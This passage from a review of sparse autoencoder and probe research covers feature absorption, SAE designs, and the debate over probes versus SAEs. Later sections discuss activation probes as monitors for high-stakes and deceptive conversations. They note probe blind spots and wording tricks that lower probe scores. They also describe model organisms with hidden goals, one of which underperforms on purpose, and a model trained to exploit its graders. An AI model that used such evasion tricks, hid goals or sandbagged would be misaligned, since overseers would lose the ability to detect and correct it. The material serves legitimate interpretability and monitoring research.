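Since the two errors push the parent's encoder row in opposite directions, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to make them cancel by giving the inner levels less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one inner level, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B they used five levels and made each level's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one, so the smallest level had a weight of about 0.32. The resulting SAE beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting and two other tests, and still did well on absorption. Heavier inner levels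 scored better on one related test, a result they could not explain. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance every pair of features.

### Other hierarchical and orthogonal designs

Some later designs penalise overlap between decoder columns. In the tidy SAE the columns are **s** and **w**, whose dot product is 0. With full absorption they are **s** and **s** + **w**, whose dot product is 1, so the penalty directly discourages absorption. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a term of this kind to a TopK SAE, aiming to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others. But 65,000 columns cannot all be perpendicular in 2,300 dimensions, and related features may overlap in the model itself. Too strong a penalty would push latents away from the features they should match.

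*C²R* (2026) similarly criticizes OrtSAE, an earlier design that constrains decoder weights. It argues that a uniform penalty can destroy rare features too early in training, so its method scales the penalty by how strongly the overlapping latents activate. The condition its argument relies on held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs examined in Gemma-2-2B, and the exceptions were mostly pairs with little absorption.

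Whether keeping vectors perpendicular reduces absorption depends heavily on which vectors are chosen. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one top-level latent's encoder row and another's decoder column, mainly to avoid duplicates. This would not discourage absorption, because with full absorption the parent's encoder row is **s** − **w** and the child's decoder column is **s** + **w**, and their dot product is 0. Any protection against absorption in that design has to come from its hierarchy.

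One way to enforce a hierarchy is to let a child's latent fire only when its parent's does. This rules out full absorption by definition, but a parent that fires at only 0.22 would still satisfy the rule. *Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) found that the rule also often pairs latents with unrelated meanings. It adds a condition on reconstruction to require a closer link, and reports finding many more true hierarchical pairs while staying competitive on standard benchmarks.

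*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of co-occurrence in the training text without changing the architecture. It reports consistently lower absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. This approach is sensible for features that only tend to occur together. It is less clear why it should help with spelling, because "short" starts with S regardless of the surrounding text.

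Absorption remains an open problem. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list it among the systematic failures of SAEs and conclude that it makes a latent an unreliable detector of its concept. They describe essentially the original check, which is to look for inputs where a probe responds, the latent does not, and another active latent points in the probe's direction. They give several remedies for latents that never fire, but none in their discussion of absorption. They also warn that SAEs trained from different random seeds often share fewer than half their features, and that few comparisons between designs account for this. Differences in seed probably don't explain the gap between 0.05 and 0.49, but they could well explain smaller differences among the newer designs.

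## Other LASR papers and the debate over sparse autoencoders and probes

### Do latents add up to realistic activations?

Absorption is a fault in individual latents, but another LASR team in 2024 tested whether a model responds to a sum of latents as it does to its own activations. Jett Janiak, Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova and Chatrik Singh Mangat did this work under Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They wrote two short papers as part of a cohort whose work went to NeurIPS workshops.

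Both papers build on a pattern that Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had found in the small model GPT-2. When they gradually pushed an early activation in some direction, the final layer changed little at first and then abruptly. The abrupt change came sooner when they pushed towards another real activation than when they pushed towards a random point. They suspected that the initial flat stretch, or activation plateau, reflects error correction, which a model would need if superposition makes its activations noisy.

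Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used this pattern to test the idea that an activation is just a "bag of SAE latents". Their procedure was:

1. Run GPT-2 on a ten-token prompt and take the last token's activation *A* after the first layer.
2. Choose a target *T* and move *A* towards it in 100 steps of length 0.5.
3. Run the remaining layers after each step and measure how far the final layer's activation has moved.
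4. Record the step at which that distance rises fastest.

$$A_n = A + 0.5\,n\,\frac{T - A}{\|T - A\|}$$

They repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of target. Real targets were activations from other prompts, and random ones came from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. To make a synthetic target, they encoded *A* with an SAE, reassigned its latent values to other latents and decoded the result. The replacements were arbitrary latents, latents that fire about as often as the originals, or "structured" sets that also preserve the cosine similarity between each latent and the strongest one.

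The KS statistic below is the largest gap between a target's cumulative distribution of jumps and that of real targets, so 0 is a perfect match. For the last two columns, each step covers 1% of the distance to the target.

| Target | Mean jump, fixed steps | KS | Mean jump, % of distance | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
| Arbitrary latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
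| Latents of similar frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, structured latents come close to real activations and arbitrary ones do not. The paper bases its main conclusion on this contrast, but much of it comes from distance, because jumps tend to happen a little past halfway to the target and the structured recipe places its targets about as far away as real ones. When the steps are relative to distance, arbitrary latents match real activations slightly better than structured ones do. The paper states the reverse in the appendix text, but the appendix table contradicts this.

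The team's other experiment is better evidence against the bag of latents. They started from each kind of activation, moved towards a random point and counted the steps until the final layer had moved by 20. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Structured sets did about as well as random points, and sets matched only for frequency did worst. SAE reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

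Absorption may be one reason why free combinations fail. After full absorption, the "starts with S" and "short" latents never fire together, but a random bag can contain both. Their sum is 2**s** + **w**, an activation the model never produces. Giglemiani and colleagues did not control for which latents occur together, and they tested only one layer of one small model, so nobody knows how much of the gap absorption explains.

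### Stable regions

The team's other paper leaves SAEs out and maps the plateaus themselves. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and the activations *A* and *B* that they produce at the last token after the first layer. They ran the first prompt again with a mixture of the two activations in place of *A*, using 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. If *F* stands for the remaining layers, the change in the output is

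$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

With dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the curve was flat near both ends and rose sharply between them. With similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions, where small changes barely affect the output, and that similar prompts share a region.

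They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The regions also appear to be much larger than polytopes, the small zones within which a network's computation is linear. Moving between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross one region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of internal gates changed sign.

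The link to meaning is the least well supported part, because the illustration uses three similar and three dissimilar pairs, and the contrast between them was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. The team saw comparable jumps in several other model families, "with a notable exception of Gemma". Most of the absorption measurements come from Gemma, so the results of the two lines of work can't simply be combined.

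If stable regions are general, the way researchers train SAEs has a weakness. The reconstruction error treats all deviations of the same length equally, even though one that crosses a region's boundary could change the model's answer and one that stays inside may change nothing.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In 2025 a LASR team chose probes over SAEs and cited the absorption paper as one of its reasons. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a way to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, using little compute. The participants were Alex McKenzie, Urja Pawar, Phil Blandfort and William Bankes, supervised by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of the University of Cambridge. In their LessWrong summary, they add that high stakes often go with pressure, which makes language models more likely to deceive.

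The paper appeared in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025. LASR Labs also advertises a best paper award from a workshop at ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference, but doesn't name the paper. The high-stakes paper is a plausible candidate because it was the first contributed talk on ICML's schedule for the actionable interpretability workshop, but that schedule lists no awards.

The team trained probes on synthetic conversations that GPT-4o had labelled as high or low stakes. A conversation has many tokens and needs a single score, so the probe types differ in how they combine tokens. Some take the average, the maximum or the last token's value. The attention probe learns two directions, θ_q for how much a token should count and θ_v for how high its stakes are:

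$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{softmax}_i(\theta_q \cdot a_i)\,(\theta_v \cdot a_i)$$

The softmax turns the first set of values into weights that add up to 1. In one of the team's examples, "jammer" had a high stakes value, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low stakes.

On real-world datasets unlike the training data, the probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters performed about as well when used as monitors. The strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did better. Probes overtook it only after further training on some labelled samples from the setting where they would be used.

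McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors. By a rough count, an 8-billion-parameter monitor does about 8 billion multiplications per token, while an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B does about 16,000, for two products with a vector of 8,192 numbers. The comparison assumes that the monitored model is running anyway and that getting its activations takes no extra computation.

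They propose using both, with the probe as a filter. In one test, they ran a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B monitor only on the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain. The combination did as well as running the Llama monitor on every conversation.

The probes' mistakes show that they respond partly to vocabulary. A question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" counted as high stakes until the team removed the word "emergency". Asking for "responsible money laundering" could lower the score, as could placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. A bigger weakness is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4o. However, human annotators substantially agreed with its labels, sometimes more than with one another.

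In a 2026 course project for BlueDot Impact, Ivan Wiryadi translated the test sets into Indonesian and ran similar probes on them without retraining. Mean AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B.

### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to probe for than stakes because it takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), another LASR paper, argues for probes that target particular kinds of deception. The team used datasets from Liar's Bench, a collection of lies by language models.

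Results from outside LASR support the diagnosis. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on eight "model organisms", which are models trained to have a hidden goal. After each answer, the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and read the activations. The probes' scores depended far more on the kind of deception than on the design of the probe. The four designs had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91, but all four did worst on an organism that deliberately underperforms at mathematics, scoring 0.60 to 0.64.

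A control in the same work shows that a high score does not prove a probe detects only lies. One organism has its hidden goal only when it is serving enterprise customers. With those customers, its denials of the goal are lies, and the probe separated them from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, the same denials are true, so a pure lie detector should score about 0.5. The probe scored 0.745, so it was also responding to something else, perhaps the subject of the question.

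A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when its false-alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the records of Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the 1% and 18.9% rates held for whole conversations, and 100 in 100,000 were deceptive, the probe would catch about 19 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That is tolerable for a filter that passes cases to a stronger monitor, but not for a system that acts on its own.

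### Google DeepMind's case against SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, so its later doubts about SAEs carry some weight. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had hoped that latents would capture the model's own concepts and so generalise better than an ordinary probe, which can rely on coincidental patterns in its training data. They tested this by detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples.

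The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, while a single latent did much worse. A combination of about 20 latents worked on familiar prompts but generalised less well than the ordinary probe. Even an ordinary probe lost accuracy when the team trained it on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations.

The DeepMind researchers counted absorption among the known faults of SAEs, and it could explain part of this result. If "harmful intent" is a parent feature with hundreds of children, 20 latents cannot cover them all, and a new kind of harmful prompt may activate a child they miss. Absorption cannot explain the loss on reconstructions, because an SAE with full absorption still reconstructs the activation exactly. That loss suggests that the SAE never captured some of the information, and fixing absorption would not restore it.

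Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 classification datasets and made the task harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. For each dataset, they picked the best of several standard methods on validation data, then added SAE probes to the candidates and picked again. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results. This is a fair test of practical value, since a researcher can always fall back on the simpler method.

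The result is not very surprising, because an SAE adds no information to the activation and is trained without labels. Where good labels exist, it can help only by making a good probe easier to find.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would shift from mainly trying to reverse-engineer whole models to choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks and trying simple methods first. Google DeepMind still released SAEs that month as part of Gemma Scope 2, using Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption.

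### The case for discovery

All of those tests start with a concept that someone has already named and labelled. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results for detecting or steering known concepts, but argue that an SAE can still reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe cannot do that, because someone must first decide what to label. McKenzie and colleagues, who favour probes, also warn that monitoring with them leaves blind spots wherever people overlook a relevant concept.

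The best-known support for this view is an experiment at Anthropic. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit its graders' biases and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, some with help from SAEs. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. But the successful teams also had the training data, so their advantage cannot be credited to SAEs alone.

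The readability of an SAE's latents can also change with little effect on their usefulness for classification. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with a version that keeps a few extremely large activation values from interfering with the SAE. To measure readability, one language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and another used it to predict where the latent would fire. With the modified version, predictions for the most important latents improved from an AUROC of 0.551 to 0.732 on Pythia-1.4B but got worse on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point on every model.

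Absorption does less harm when researchers use latents to discover concepts than when they use them to detect concepts. A "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" still has examples that suggest the right concept. The exception matters if the researcher then trains a probe to detect that concept, using the texts on which the latent fired as positives and all other texts as negatives. "Short" then gets the wrong label, and the probe learns the same exception. To avoid this, the researcher has to label texts independently of the latent.

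The defence is also weaker for safety than for generating hypotheses. An auditor often wants to know that a model has no hidden goal, and the lack of a suspicious latent is poor evidence of that. The SAE may fail to capture the goal, or absorption may have scattered it over many narrow latents that look harmless.

### SAEs, probes and readouts in 2026

By 2026 probes had the clearest practical role. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the LASR high-stakes paper as evidence that probes work as monitors, and reports that its findings informed probes now running in Gemini. It also found that probes trained on short inputs often fail on long ones. Josh Engels, a supporter of probes on the same team, wrote that people should usually classify text with a language model, but that probes are sometimes better when cost matters or for safety concerns such as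 deception.

A newer option is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. Like an SAE, it needs no labelled examples of the concept, but it produces a sentence instead of a list of latents. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses one to audit models with implanted quirks. The oracle's input is either the model's raw activations or the difference between those and the activations of the model before the quirk was added. A language model then grades how relevant each description is to the true quirk.

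The researchers tried two layers and reported the better score, which favors the oracle because an auditor who does not know the quirk cannot tell which layer gave the better answer. The oracle's description may also be fluent but wrong, so it needs a separate check, whereas anyone can inspect the texts on which an SAE latent fired.

The field has not settled on one approach. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad et al., 2026) argues for making practical use a core objective of interpretability, without playing down exploratory work. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the ICML 2026 *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* around the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious research. The most defensible way to use SAEs is alongside other tools. Wiryadi's project is a small example. It used probes to detect high-stakes conversations, then an SAE to help find what the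 probes' errors had in common.
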